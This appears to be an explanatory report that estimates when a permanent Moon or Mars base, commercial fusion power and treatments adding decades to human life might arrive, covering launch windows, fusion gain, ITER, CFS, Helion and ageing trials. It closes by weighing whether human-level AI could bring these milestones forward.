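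China's schedule has been steadier. In 2023 its space agency set a goal of landing astronauts before 2030 and has kept to that date. In August 2025 its engineers tested the lander's descent and take-off on a rig on Earth. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in October that China plans to land a crew within three years, according to KFYI's *NASA Reveals New Timeline For Artemis Moon Base Missions* (2026). China and Russia also plan a research station near the lunar south pole, with a basic version by about 2035 and a larger one by about 2050. They intend it to run for long periods without people, so the basic version might never count as a permanent base.

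### Musk's dates for Mars

Musk has been giving dates for Mars for a decade, and SpaceX has missed every one that has come due.

| When SpaceX or Musk gave the date | What would happen | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | A small Dragon capsule lands without a crew | 2018 | SpaceX cancelled it in 2017 |
| September 2016 | The first crew leaves | 2024 | No launch |
| September 2017 | Two cargo ships land, and a crew follows | 2022 and 2024 | No launch |
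| December 2020 | People land | 2026, or 2024 with luck | No launch |
| September 2024 | Uncrewed Starships leave, and a crew follows | 2026 and 2028 | No uncrewed launch in 2026; Musk now expects the uncrewed landing after 2030 |
| March 2025 | People land | 2029, or more likely 2031 | Not yet due, but the newer dates rule out 2029 |
| February 2026 | Work starts on a Mars city | 2031–2033 | Not yet due |
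| December 2026 | An uncrewed Starship lands | 2031–2032 | Not yet due |

In September 2017 an uncrewed Starship landing was expected to be five years away, and in December 2026 it was expected to be five to six years away. SpaceX built the rocket and flew it to orbit in the meantime, so it would be unreasonable to extend that trend and forecast that the landing will never happen. The company has also delivered other projects years late, such as its Falcon Heavy rocket, which Musk announced for 2013 and which flew in 2018. This record is a good reason to add years to Musk's dates.

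Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) recalls that Musk turned to the Moon in February 2026, where a city could take under ten years to build, compared with more than twenty on Mars. His main reason was that SpaceX could learn from its mistakes much faster, because it could launch to the Moon every ten days and arrive in two. The argument is sound, and it also explains why target dates for Mars slip so easily.

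### How few failures a Mars plan can absorb

Earth goes round the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth overtakes Mars every 1 ÷ (1/365 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days, or roughly 26 months. A ship can reach Mars on a reasonable amount of propellant only if it leaves during the few weeks shortly before Earth catches up. The trip then takes six to nine months.

The table lists four steps in order, one per launch window: an uncrewed landing, a cargo delivery, a crewed landing, and the arrival of a second crew that turns the site into a permanent base. The dates are approximate.

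| Ships leave Earth | Ships reach Mars | If the first Starship leaves in 2028–29 | If it leaves in 2031 | If it leaves in 2031 and crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 2027 | – | – | – |
| Around New Year 2029 | Autumn 2029 | Uncrewed landing | – | – |
| Early 2031 | Autumn 2031 | Cargo | Uncrewed landing | Crash |
| Spring 2033 | Late 2033 | Crewed landing | Cargo | Uncrewed landing |
| Summer 2035 | Early 2036 | Second crew, permanent base | Crewed landing | Cargo |
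| Late summer 2037 | Spring 2038 | Spare | Second crew, permanent base | Crewed landing |

To meet Musk's target of landing in five to six years, a ship would in practice have to leave in early 2031. If it missed that window, it would leave in spring 2033 and land about seven years from now, so even a short delay would mean missing the target.

Even if the first ship leaves in 2028–29, establishing a permanent base on Mars by the end of 2036 would require every step to succeed on the first attempt. On Musk's current schedule, a crew would land early in 2036 if everything worked, and the base would come no earlier than 2038. If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding at each attempt, four steps in four launch windows would all succeed 24% of the time. One spare window would raise that to 53% but add more than two years.

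SpaceX could save time by combining steps. If it sent five ships in the first window, for example, those that landed safely could also deliver the cargo. But the five would share a design, so one flaw in the landing system could destroy them all, and the next attempt would still be 26 months away.

The need for propellant to get a crew home is also a reason to go more slowly. SpaceX plans to make it on Mars from ice and carbon dioxide, and a cautious planner would want the tanks there full before anyone left Earth. Equipment that landed in late 2033 would have about a year and a half to fill them before the crew's departure in summer 2035, with nobody there to repair it.

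A crew that landed early in 2036 would normally start home in mid-2037, but its replacements could not arrive until spring 2038. To keep the base occupied, some of the first crew would have to stay until the next return window, in 2039.

### Why a base is not yet a settlement

Engineers and doctors have shown much less of what a settlement requires than of what a base requires. People at a base can go home when they fall ill and import whatever they cannot make, but settlers must be able to live there their whole lives.

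Life support is the most advanced part of the technology for settlement. The International Space Station recovers about 98% of its water and roughly half of the oxygen in the carbon dioxide that astronauts breathe out, but nearly all of its food comes from Earth. Attempts on Earth to recycle air, water and food in a sealed system have had mixed results. In Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse complex in Arizona, eight people lived for two years from 1991 and grew most of their food, but soil microbes used up so much oxygen that the managers had to pump more in. In Beijing, groups of four volunteers took turns living in a smaller facility, Lunar Palace 1, for a total of 370 days, and the facility recycled about 98% of its materials. Both facilities depended on outside electricity and spare parts.

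A small settlement could import food instead of closing the cycle. At the space station's rate of about 1.8 kilograms of food per person per day, including packaging, 100 people would need 140 tonnes between Mars launch windows. Two Starships could carry that if each delivers the 100 tonnes SpaceX promises. Growing the food would take a lot of power. As a rough estimate, one person's crops need 40 square metres under lamps that use 250 watts per square metre, or 10 kilowatts in total. The 20-kilowatt reactor in NASA's Moon base plan could light crops for two people, with no power left for anything else. Sunlight would reduce the need for lamps, especially on Mars, where nights are much shorter than on the Moon.

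Radiation is a serious problem, but builders know how to reduce it. An instrument on NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day on the way to Mars and 0.64 on the surface. At those rates, 360 days of travel and 500 days on Mars would expose a crew member to about 1,000 millisieverts, while NASA's career limit for astronauts is 600. By the usual estimate, 1,000 millisieverts adds about five percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. The crew members who stayed until 2039 to keep the base open would receive about 1,500 without extra shielding. A few metres of soil over the habitat would block most of the dose on the surface, so settlers could live fairly safely if they spent most of their lives underground.

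Researchers know much less about the health effects of low gravity. The Moon's gravity is a sixth of Earth's, and Mars's is a little over a third. Doctors have studied people who spent months in weightlessness, who lose 1% or more of the bone in their hips each month if they don't exercise enough. But nobody has spent more than about three days in lunar gravity. Martian gravity might prevent most of the harm caused by weightlessness or very little of it.

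Pregnancy and childhood are the hardest part of this problem, because people in a settlement, by definition, raise families there. Mouse embryos have developed for a few days on the space station, and rats that spent part of their pregnancy in orbit have given birth back on Earth. No mammal has gone from conception to birth in space, let alone grown up there and had healthy young. Researchers could study this in Earth orbit by breeding mice in a laboratory that rotates to imitate Martian gravity. Studying several generations of mice would take a year or two, and studying longer-lived animals would take many more years. Nobody has started either programme.

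Local manufacturing is at a similarly early stage. MOXIE, an experiment on NASA's Perseverance rover, made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air over two years, at up to 12 grams an hour. A small rocket carrying a crew off Mars would need about 25 tonnes of oxygen. Making that much would take nearly 240 years at MOXIE's best rate, so a plant would need about 200 times that rate to finish in 14 months. Making oxygen is one of the easier jobs. A self-sustaining settlement would also need to make its own medicines, pumps and computer chips, which on Earth depend on suppliers in many countries.

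### How many people a settlement needs

Published estimates of the smallest workable population run from 22 to a million, mostly because they answer different questions.

In *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023), Edgar Arguello and colleagues at George Mason University simulated a mining outpost for up to 28 years. The settlers had four personality types and suffered accidents, stress and late deliveries. The smallest starting population that kept the outpost going was 22. The settlers relied on supplies from Earth, so the result applies to a permanent base, not to a community that could survive alone.

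In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, Jean-Marc Salotti (2020) calculated, for an example settlement, that at least 110 people would be needed to survive if supplies stopped. A single settler would never have enough hours to grow food, make tools and maintain the air supply. In a larger group, people can specialise and share equipment, so each person has less work to do, and at 110 people the work fits into the time they have. Nobody knows how long these jobs would take on Mars, and the minimum would be higher if they took longer than Salotti assumed. The estimate also leaves out much of modern industry, so the settlers would live simply and could probably not replace a failed computer.

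Researchers use genetic models to test whether a small group would become inbred. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi (2018) simulated a starship on a journey of 6,300 years and found that 98 people were enough, provided strict rules controlled who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of about five generations, to leave room for disasters and ordinary family life. Both figures are for groups that no newcomers ever join. A Mars settlement could receive immigrants or frozen sperm and eggs every 26 months, so genetics is unlikely to limit it while ships keep coming.

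Musk estimates that a self-sustaining city needs a million people. This is a rough guess about the size of an industrial economy, not a model result, but it is probably closer to the truth than 110 people for a settlement that has to make its own electronics. In 2016 Musk thought the city would take 40 to 100 years to reach a million people after the first ship left. If that ship leaves in 2031, the city would become self-sustaining between 2071 and 2131 by his estimate.

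### The case for waiting

The best-known sceptical account is *A City on Mars* (2023), by the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith. They began their research as enthusiasts and concluded that settlement is possible but should not happen soon. They give much weight to the unknowns about birth and childhood, because children born on Mars, unlike adult settlers, could not consent to the risks. They also doubt that Mars could sell anything to Earth that would pay for its imports, and think that even a badly damaged Earth would be easier to live on. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory but does not settle who may use the few best sites on the Moon, and the Weinersmiths fear that a rush for those sites could lead to conflict. They would rather spend decades on research and then send a large group, an approach they call "wait-and-go-big".

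Advocates of settlement reply that some of these obstacles are smaller than they look, and that people will solve others only by going. Robert Zubrin, the founder of the Mars Society, argued in *The Case for Mars* (1996) that the radiation on a round trip would add about one percentage point to an astronaut's risk of fatal cancer, less than the risk many smokers accept. Curiosity's measurements suggest a risk several times higher, but plenty of volunteers would still take it. In *The New World on Mars* (2024), Zubrin proposes that settlers support themselves by selling patents to Earth, since a shortage of workers would push them to invent better machines. Musk adds that waiting is risky because civilisation may not always be rich and stable enough to build such rockets.

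These replies work better for a base than for a settlement. Volunteers can accept a higher risk of cancer, and a government or a billionaire can pay for a base that earns nothing, as governments already do in Antarctica. For a settlement, neither point is evidence that children would be healthy, and inventors can sell patents from Earth without paying to live on Mars. The argument about learning by going is stronger for the Moon, because a sick settler could be home in days.

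The Weinersmiths' case is less convincing as a forecast of what people will do, because it is largely about what would be wise. A company or country in a hurry might allow families before the research was finished. That could bring the first births forward, but a settlement whose children grew up with weak bones might not last.

### A range of dates for each step

The early dates in this table require nearly everything to go right. The likely ranges are rough judgments that allow for delays like those in Artemis and Starship, but not for any large speedup from AI or robots.

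| Step | Moon: earliest | Moon: likely range | Mars: earliest | Mars: likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next crewed landing (the first, for Mars) | 2028 | 2028–2031 | Late 2033 | 2036–2050 |
| Permanent base | 2033 | 2036–2050 | Early 2036 | 2040–2065 |
| Settlement | About 2040 | 2050 or later, perhaps never | Mid-2040s | 2060 or later, perhaps never |
| Self-sustaining settlement | 2070s | After 2100, perhaps never | 2070s | After 2100, perhaps never |

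The range for the next Moon landing is narrow because two American companies and China are all building landers, and only one of them has to succeed. The ranges for Mars are much wider because only SpaceX is close to having a suitable rocket, Musk has just given the Moon priority, and three failures would cause a delay of six and a half years.

The settlement dates have no upper limit because they don't depend on engineering alone. Antarctica has breathable air, normal gravity and decades-old permanent bases, but it still has no self-supporting towns. If pregnancy in low gravity turns out to be unsafe, people might live on the Moon and Mars only for a few years at a time, however good the rockets become.

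If human-level AI arrives by the end of 2027, a Moon landing will probably follow within ten years, and a permanent Moon base could too. A crewed Mars landing would fit in that period only if SpaceX didn't fall even one launch window behind its current schedule, and a settlement on either world would almost certainly come too late. If the AI arrives in 2050, a settlement within the following ten years is easier to imagine.

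## Timeline evidence for fusion power and much longer lives

Fusion power and much longer lives face different delays. Physicists already know how to fuse atomic nuclei, but engineers still have to build machines that do it well enough to sell electricity. Nobody has found a treatment that adds decades to human life, and proving that one works would probably take about twenty years.

### Energy gain and net electricity

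Most fusion projects join deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at more than 100 million degrees. Physicists measure success by the gain, Q, the energy released by fusion divided by the energy delivered to heat the fuel. A gain above 1 is often called "net energy", but it leaves out the electricity that the heaters waste and the heat that a power plant loses in generating electricity.

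Suppose a plant's heaters draw 20 megawatts of electricity to deliver 10 megawatts to the fuel, and the plant turns 40% of its heat into electricity.

| Gain (Q) | Total heat, including the heaters' | Electricity made | Left after running the heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 MW | 8 MW | −12 MW |
| 4 | 50 MW | 20 MW | 0 |
| 10 | 110 MW | 44 MW | 24 MW |
| 25 | 260 MW | 104 MW | 84 MW |

This plant needs a gain of 4 just to run its own heaters, and more to run its pumps and refrigerators.

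Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which fires lasers at a tiny capsule of fuel, has achieved a gain above 1, meaning that the fuel released more energy than the lasers delivered. Its first success, in late 2022, released 3.15 megajoules, according to Notebookcheck. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that the current record, set in April 2025, is 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 4.13.

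But NIF's lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot. A power plant could turn the record output into roughly one kilowatt-hour, about 1% of the electricity used. NIF would need a gain of about 365 to break even with these lasers. Lasers with 10% efficiency would cut that to about 25, but a power plant's lasers would also have to fire several times a second for years. Debris has damaged NIF's optics so much that operators have temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules.

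An upgraded National Ignition Facility (NIF) could begin operating in 2032 and release more than 30 megajoules per shot (Brunton, *National Ignition Facility Update*, 2026). That would be only a tenth of the electricity its lasers draw today. The US nuclear weapons agency approved the upgrade in April to help it assess and modernise the weapons stockpile (NNSA, 2026), so NIF's schedule is weak evidence of when anyone will sell fusion power. No fusion experiment has yet made more electricity than its facility consumes (nuclear-news, *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth*, 2026).

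### ITER's schedule

Most of the other large projects use tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the hot fuel in place with magnets. The largest is ITER, which the European Union, the United States, China and four other members are building in France. ITER now plans to start research in 2034, run its magnets at full energy in 2036 and use deuterium and tritium from 2039. In June, the project's governing council said work was continuing under this schedule (ITER, 2026).

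ITER's members founded the fusion project in 2006 and expected it to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2016. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* lists later targets of 2019, 2020 and 2025. In 2024, ITER announced the present schedule, which puts the start in 2034, again ten years away. These dates slightly overstate the delay, because the machine that starts in 2034 will be more complete than the one planned for 2025. Nuclear Engineering International attributes part of the delay to defects that needed repair and a decision to line the chamber with tungsten instead of beryllium.

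ITER aims for a gain of at least 10 in its first years with tritium, but it will not generate electricity. If governments waited for its results before designing a power plant, that plant would be very unlikely to open before the 2050s. Earlier fusion power therefore depends on projects that proceed without ITER's results.

### Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), founded by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is building a tokamak called SPARC. Its main advantage is stronger magnets, which allow it to be much smaller than ITER. At a fixed ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, the fusion power from each cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field is 12.2 tesla and ITER's is 5.3, so at the same ratio SPARC would produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre. The real advantage is smaller because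 the two machines would run at different ratios.

CFS predicts that SPARC will produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power at a gain above 10. Shankland (2026) argues on the company's behalf, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that this leaves a wide margin for reaching a gain of 1. Reviewers of the early design doubted the magnets more than the physics, and CFS has since tested 13 of the 18 main magnets. SPARC could reach a gain of 1 either with the magnets at full strength and an ordinary plasma, or with the magnets at lower strength and a plasma whose edge stays hotter.

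NIF's history is a reason for some caution. It opened in 2009 with the goal of reaching a gain above 1 by 2012, but reached it ten years late. Physicists have much more experience with tokamaks than they had with NIF's capsules, so a similar delay at SPARC is unlikely, but the first runs may still bring surprises.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems' SPARC reactor was about 80% complete in July, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* (2026). Construction is expected to finish in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion*. The company once aimed for a first plasma in 2026 (Chesterfield Business News) but moved the target to 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The first plasma will be a low-power test, so a gain above 1 will come later.

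CFS still aims to open ARC, its first power plant, in the early 2030s, despite SPARC's delay. ARC should supply 400 megawatts to the grid in Virginia, and Google and the energy company Eni have agreed to buy more than half of its output. A spokesperson told ENR that construction could start in 2027 or 2028, about when SPARC begins running. Starting then would save time, but CFS would have to commit to much of ARC's design before learning much from SPARC. If it instead waited for a strong result in 2028 and then took six years to build ARC, about as long as SPARC is taking, the plant would open in 2034. CFS also still has to raise part of the money.

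ARC, unlike SPARC, will have to make its own tritium fuel. A plant of its size would burn more than 50 kilograms of tritium in a year at full power, about twice the world's civilian stock. It would make tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which nobody has done at the scale of a power plant. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* describes plans to test the process at a new British facility. ARC also needs materials that can withstand years of neutron bombardment, and SPARC will not run long enough to test them.

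### Helion

Helion, another American company, has an earlier target and a less familiar design. It compresses pulses of plasma with magnets and plans to take electricity directly from the plasma as it expands, without making steam. If it can recover most of the energy that goes into each pulse, it can make net electricity at a much lower gain than ARC needs.

Helion had expected its prototype, Polaris, to show net electricity as early as 2024. It has since reduced that goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which would not require Polaris to produce more electricity than it uses. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, also found that Helion had removed a prediction that its first power plant, Orion, would start producing electricity by 2028. On its website, Helion now promises "initial operations" that year without saying what they are. The new target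 for Orion's full 50 megawatts is the end of 2030, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026).

Helion's contract with Microsoft requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operating by the end of 2028. Helion might be able to meet that condition without selling a steady supply of electricity, which would fall short of the fusion milestone.

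Two physicists questioned in 2026 papers whether Helion's design can work at all. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion assumes that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, but Karl Lackner found that they probably cannot. Helion replied that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the nuclei cool. A published measurement of net electricity from Polaris would answer most of the criticism. Until there is one, Orion's earlier date deserves less confidence than ARC's.

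### From a first plant to national supply

The first fusion plant will add almost nothing to a large country's electricity supply. If ARC ran 90% of the time, it would generate about 3.2 terawatt-hours a year, less than a thousandth of what the United States uses. Supplying 5% of US electricity would take about 70 such plants. If one were running in 2033 and the number doubled every three years, the country would have 64 by 2051.

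Nuclear fission grew at about that speed. The first full-scale American fission plant opened in 1957, and about 17 years later fission was supplying over 5% of the country's electricity. Fusion could grow faster if companies made most of each plant in factories, but it would have to compete with solar power and batteries, which are cheap and getting cheaper.

The dates in this table are rough judgments on the same basis as those for the Moon and Mars.

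| Step | Earliest | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| A tokamak reaches a gain above 1 | 2027 | 2028–2031 |
| A plant makes more electricity than it uses | 2030 | 2033–2045 |
| A plant sells electricity steadily | 2031 | 2034–2050 |
| Fusion supplies 5% of a large country's electricity | Mid-2040s | After 2050, perhaps never |

By the end of 2036, a company could plausibly be selling fusion electricity, but fusion could not be a major source of power. Building and testing account for most of the wait for a first plant. Gaps in knowledge, mainly about tritium and wall materials, matter more for whether the plant can keep running and make a profit. In the United States, approval should be a small part of the delay, because regulators treat fusion machines like particle accelerators (Paleja, 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant*). Washington State gave Orion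 its two radiation licences in June (Łysoń, 2026, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*).

Investors put a record $3.8 billion into fusion companies in the first eight months of 2026, and Chinese officials want an industrial prototype by 2035. The chance that at least one project succeeds is therefore higher than ARC's or Orion's alone. However, all the tokamaks need tritium and durable walls, so a problem with either could delay many of them at once.

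### Why it takes so long to prove that a treatment adds decades

Operators can show that a fusion plant works within months of opening it, but researchers can't confirm that a treatment adds decades to people's lives until enough treated people have lived longer than expected.

In a simple model of a rich country, 70-year-olds have about a 2% chance of dying within a year, and that risk doubles roughly every eight years. They live another 16 years on average. A treatment that halved the risk at every later age would add 6 years, raising the average to 22, while one that cut it to an eighth would add 20, raising the average to 36.

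| Years after treatment begins | Alive out of 1,000, untreated | Death rate halved | Death rate cut to an eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 880 | 940 | 985 |
| 20 | 340 | 585 | 875 |
| 30 | 55 | 240 | 700 |

A trial with 1,000 people in each group could detect a very powerful treatment within five years, because about 15 treated people would have died compared with 120 untreated ones. But it could not show whether the benefit would last. A treatment that stopped working in the sixth year would give the same result at five years and add far less than two decades of life. After twenty years, when most of the untreated group had died, the evidence would be very strong.

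Researchers could get an answer sooner if they had a marker, a measurement that reliably predicts how long people will live. Regulators already approve some heart drugs for lowering cholesterol or blood pressure. The leading candidates for ageing are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical tags on their DNA. In a two-year American trial called CALERIE, people who ate about 12% fewer calories aged 2–3% more slowly on one clock, but two others showed no significant change. Nobody knows which of these clocks, if any, predicts extra years of life after a treatment.

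A plausible marker can also mislead doctors badly. In the 1980s, they gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known sign of danger. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial found that patients who took the drugs were more than twice as likely to die. Before researchers can trust a marker for ageing, they need at least one treatment that changes both the marker and how long people live, and they don't have one yet.

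### The demographic argument against radical life extension

The best-known argument that much longer lives are a distant prospect is *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), by Jay Olshansky, Bradley Willcox and colleagues. They studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries whose people live longest. They defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of three years per decade, about the pace of the twentieth century, and found that gains had generally slowed to well below that. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless someone finds a way to slow ageing.

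Life expectancy in rich countries has become harder to raise, partly because these countries have already prevented nearly all the infant deaths they can. Saving a baby adds about 80 years to one life, while saving an 85-year-old from a heart attack adds only a few, because cancer, dementia or another heart attack soon follows. Even a cure for every cancer would raise life expectancy by only about three years. To add two decades of life after 70, medicine would have to prevent about seven in eight deaths at every age, from nearly every cause.

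The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel had made the main case for the other side in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002). They showed that the highest national life expectancy had risen by almost two and a half years per decade since 1840, while experts repeatedly announced limits that it soon passed. In 1928 Louis Dublin put the limit at about 65 years, not knowing that life expectancy for women in New Zealand had already exceeded it.

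That record is a good reason to distrust any exact limit, but newer evidence supports Olshansky's claim that gains in life expectancy are slowing. José Andrade and colleagues (2025) used six methods to forecast how long people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries will live. Under every method, life expectancy rose more slowly than it had for earlier generations, and no generation reached an average of 100 years.

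Another reply is that the slowdown is real but doesn't settle the matter, because past trends reflect medicine that treats one disease at a time. Olshansky and colleagues make an explicit exception for treatments that slow ageing. The biologist Steven Austad expects such treatments, and in 2000 he bet Olshansky that somebody already alive would reach 150, with the winner's heirs to collect the money in 2150. The longest confirmed life so far is that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

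The demographic argument is therefore strong evidence that ordinary medical progress will not add decades to people's lives. It is weak evidence about whether researchers will learn to slow ageing, and the trials matter more on that question.

### Trials of treatments for ageing

Of the existing drugs researchers have tested, the most promising in animals is rapamycin, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection. In a 2009 experiment, male mice that started it at roughly the equivalent of human age 60 lived 9% longer, and females lived 14% longer. A similar effect in people would add about ten years, a large gain but not decades. In PEARL, a trial that gave 114 people low doses or a placebo for 48 weeks, rapamycin seemed safe but did not reduce deep belly fat, the main outcome. The trial was far too small and short to measure survival.

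A trial called TAME would test over about six years whether the diabetes drug metformin delays heart disease, cancer, dementia and death in 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. Nir Barzilai and colleagues designed it around 2015, then spent most of the following decade looking for money, because metformin is a cheap generic drug that no company can profit much from testing. They also hoped to create a route to approval for drugs that target ageing, since the US drug regulator, the FDA, normally approves drugs only for particular diseases.

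Cellular reprogramming is more ambitious. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory found that four genes can return an adult mouse cell to an embryo-like state. Researchers now try to switch on some of these genes briefly, so that a cell becomes younger in some respects but keeps its function. Reprogramming a cell too far can cause tumours. In one experiment, three of the genes doubled the remaining life of very old mice, from about 9 weeks to 18.5. Because treatment began at 124 weeks of age, their whole lives were only about 7% longer.

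In January 2026 the FDA cleared Life Biosciences to run the first human trial of this method. The trial, which mainly tests safety, delivers the three genes to one eye in people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and easy to examine. Even complete success would leave researchers far from treating the brain, heart and blood vessels together, and failure of any one of these can kill.

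Within ten years, researchers could learn whether cellular reprogramming is safe in a few organs, whether a drug delays several diseases of old age at once, and perhaps which aging clock to trust. They could not show in that time that a treatment adds decades of life. The largest part of the delay is missing knowledge, because nobody has a treatment that comes close. Testing one would then add about twenty years, and more money could not shorten the wait to see how long participants survive. Approval might come much sooner if the treatment also worked against a disease, so millions of people could be taking it before anyone knew how long they would live. If a large trial of such a treatment started in 2032, strong proof would arrive around 2052, too late to fall in the same decade as human-level AI that arrived in 2027.

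## Whether human-level AI would bring the other milestones forward

The date ranges given so far for the Moon, Mars, fusion and longer lives assume that people keep inventing and building at roughly the present pace. Human-level AI might speed up work in many fields at once, and the milestones would then be much more likely to arrive in the same decade than the separate dates suggest. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed case for such a speed-up in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will more likely than not follow within ten years, unless governments or companies agree to slow down.

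### A century of progress in a decade

The argument depends on how fast research effort grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers needed to contribute as much.

1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. More computing power and better algorithms make training over ten times as effective each year, which cuts the cost of running AI of a given ability to about a tenth. The computing power available for running it also grows about 2.5-fold, and 10 × 2.5 = 25.
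3. Within about two decades, and possibly within one, AI will match the research effort of all human researchers together.
4. AI's effort will keep growing after that. In a conservative case, training runs stop getting bigger and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, but effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.
5. Progress grows more slowly than effort, but a century of progress in a decade needs only about 600 times as much effort.

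The figure of 600 comes from a standard model in growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so ten times as many researchers make progress only 5.6 times as fast. Dividing by A^2.4 accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so each time technology doubles, the same research effort produces growth less than a fifth as fast.

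If effort grows by 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Raising that rate tenfold at once would require a 21.5-fold jump in effort. Because ideas get harder to find, maintaining the higher rate would then require effort to grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over ten years. The total increase in effort would be roughly 620-fold. In the conservative case, effort increases ten-million-fold, which MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate is enough for more than 300 years of progress in a decade.

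The paper then raises the requirement to 10,000 to allow for laboratories and experiments that cannot grow as fast as AI. That still leaves a thousandfold margin. (A later passage in the paper puts conservative growth at ten billion, but the table it relies on gives ten million.) The margin is so large that whether AI effort grows fivefold or threefold a year hardly matters. The conclusion depends much more on what AI can do and on whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

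To greatly speed up research, AI has to match people at nearly all the thinking involved, including choosing what to work on. Anthropic's models were still poor at making that choice in 2026. If people have to keep making it, adding millions of AI researchers will do little to speed up the work.

The allowance for experiments is also open to doubt. It assumes that enough extra thought can always compensate for a fixed number of laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher model, credited to the economist Phil Trammell, in which AI soon finishes the work that can be done in parallel, then has to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. A ten-million-fold increase raises growth to 19.6% a year, above the roughly 15% needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. They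 concede that the case is then no longer clear, especially since the model leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find.

Effort would also reach that level only at the end of the decade. If it rose at a steady rate, growth would average about 10.6% a year, seven times the usual rate, and the decade would still produce roughly seventy years' worth of ordinary progress.

The more important point for whether the milestones cluster is that the forecast covers technology as a whole. The century of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and kinds of biology that rely on simulation, even if medicine made no progress at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this point to answer the objection about slow experiments. It's a good defence, but it means they could be right about the decade even if it brought no fusion power, longevity treatment or off-Earth settlement.

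### Factories and robots that make more of themselves

Putting people on the Moon requires building rockets and habitats as well as designing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse separately argue that AI could cause an "industrial explosion" in this kind of physical production. Machines now need people to run them, so a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers. If AI and dexterous robots could do nearly all skilled labour, they could mine the materials, run the power plants and assemble more robots, so production could keep doubling without more workers.

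Some forecasters think output could double every few years or even every few months, judging by how fast manufacturers now build factories and robots. They do not expect energy to run short soon, because people use the equivalent of only 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Whether this would help within a decade depends on how quickly the stock of robots doubles. A stock that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, but one that doubles every three years grows only tenfold. Growth would also start slowly because people would have to help build the first robots. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they expected rapid improvement.

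A settlement needs robots far more than a first fusion plant does, because thousands of people can work on a plant in Virginia, while every worker on the Moon needs air, food and shelter. If 100 tonnes of machinery on the Moon could copy itself once a year, there would be about 100,000 tonnes after ten years, enough for a large town. If 5% of each machine, such as its chips and motors, still had to come from Earth, the imports would total about 5,000 tonnes. Delivering them would take about 50 Starship landings at 100 tonnes each, or 600 launches at a dozen per landing, which is a large but imaginable job. But nobody has built machinery that can make nearly all of itself from raw rock, even on Earth.

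Robots would also do little to shorten the research on pregnancy and childhood in low gravity, because they could look after the mice used in it but couldn't make them grow up faster.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

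Amodei argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a few broad discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Small groups often made these discoveries, and in many cases could have made them years earlier. A very large number of expert AI researchers might therefore make such discoveries ten times as often. He doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because experiments on cells and animals take time and often have to run one after another. He also thinks clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only a little, so detecting the benefit takes many patients and a long time. More effective drugs would need smaller, shorter trials.

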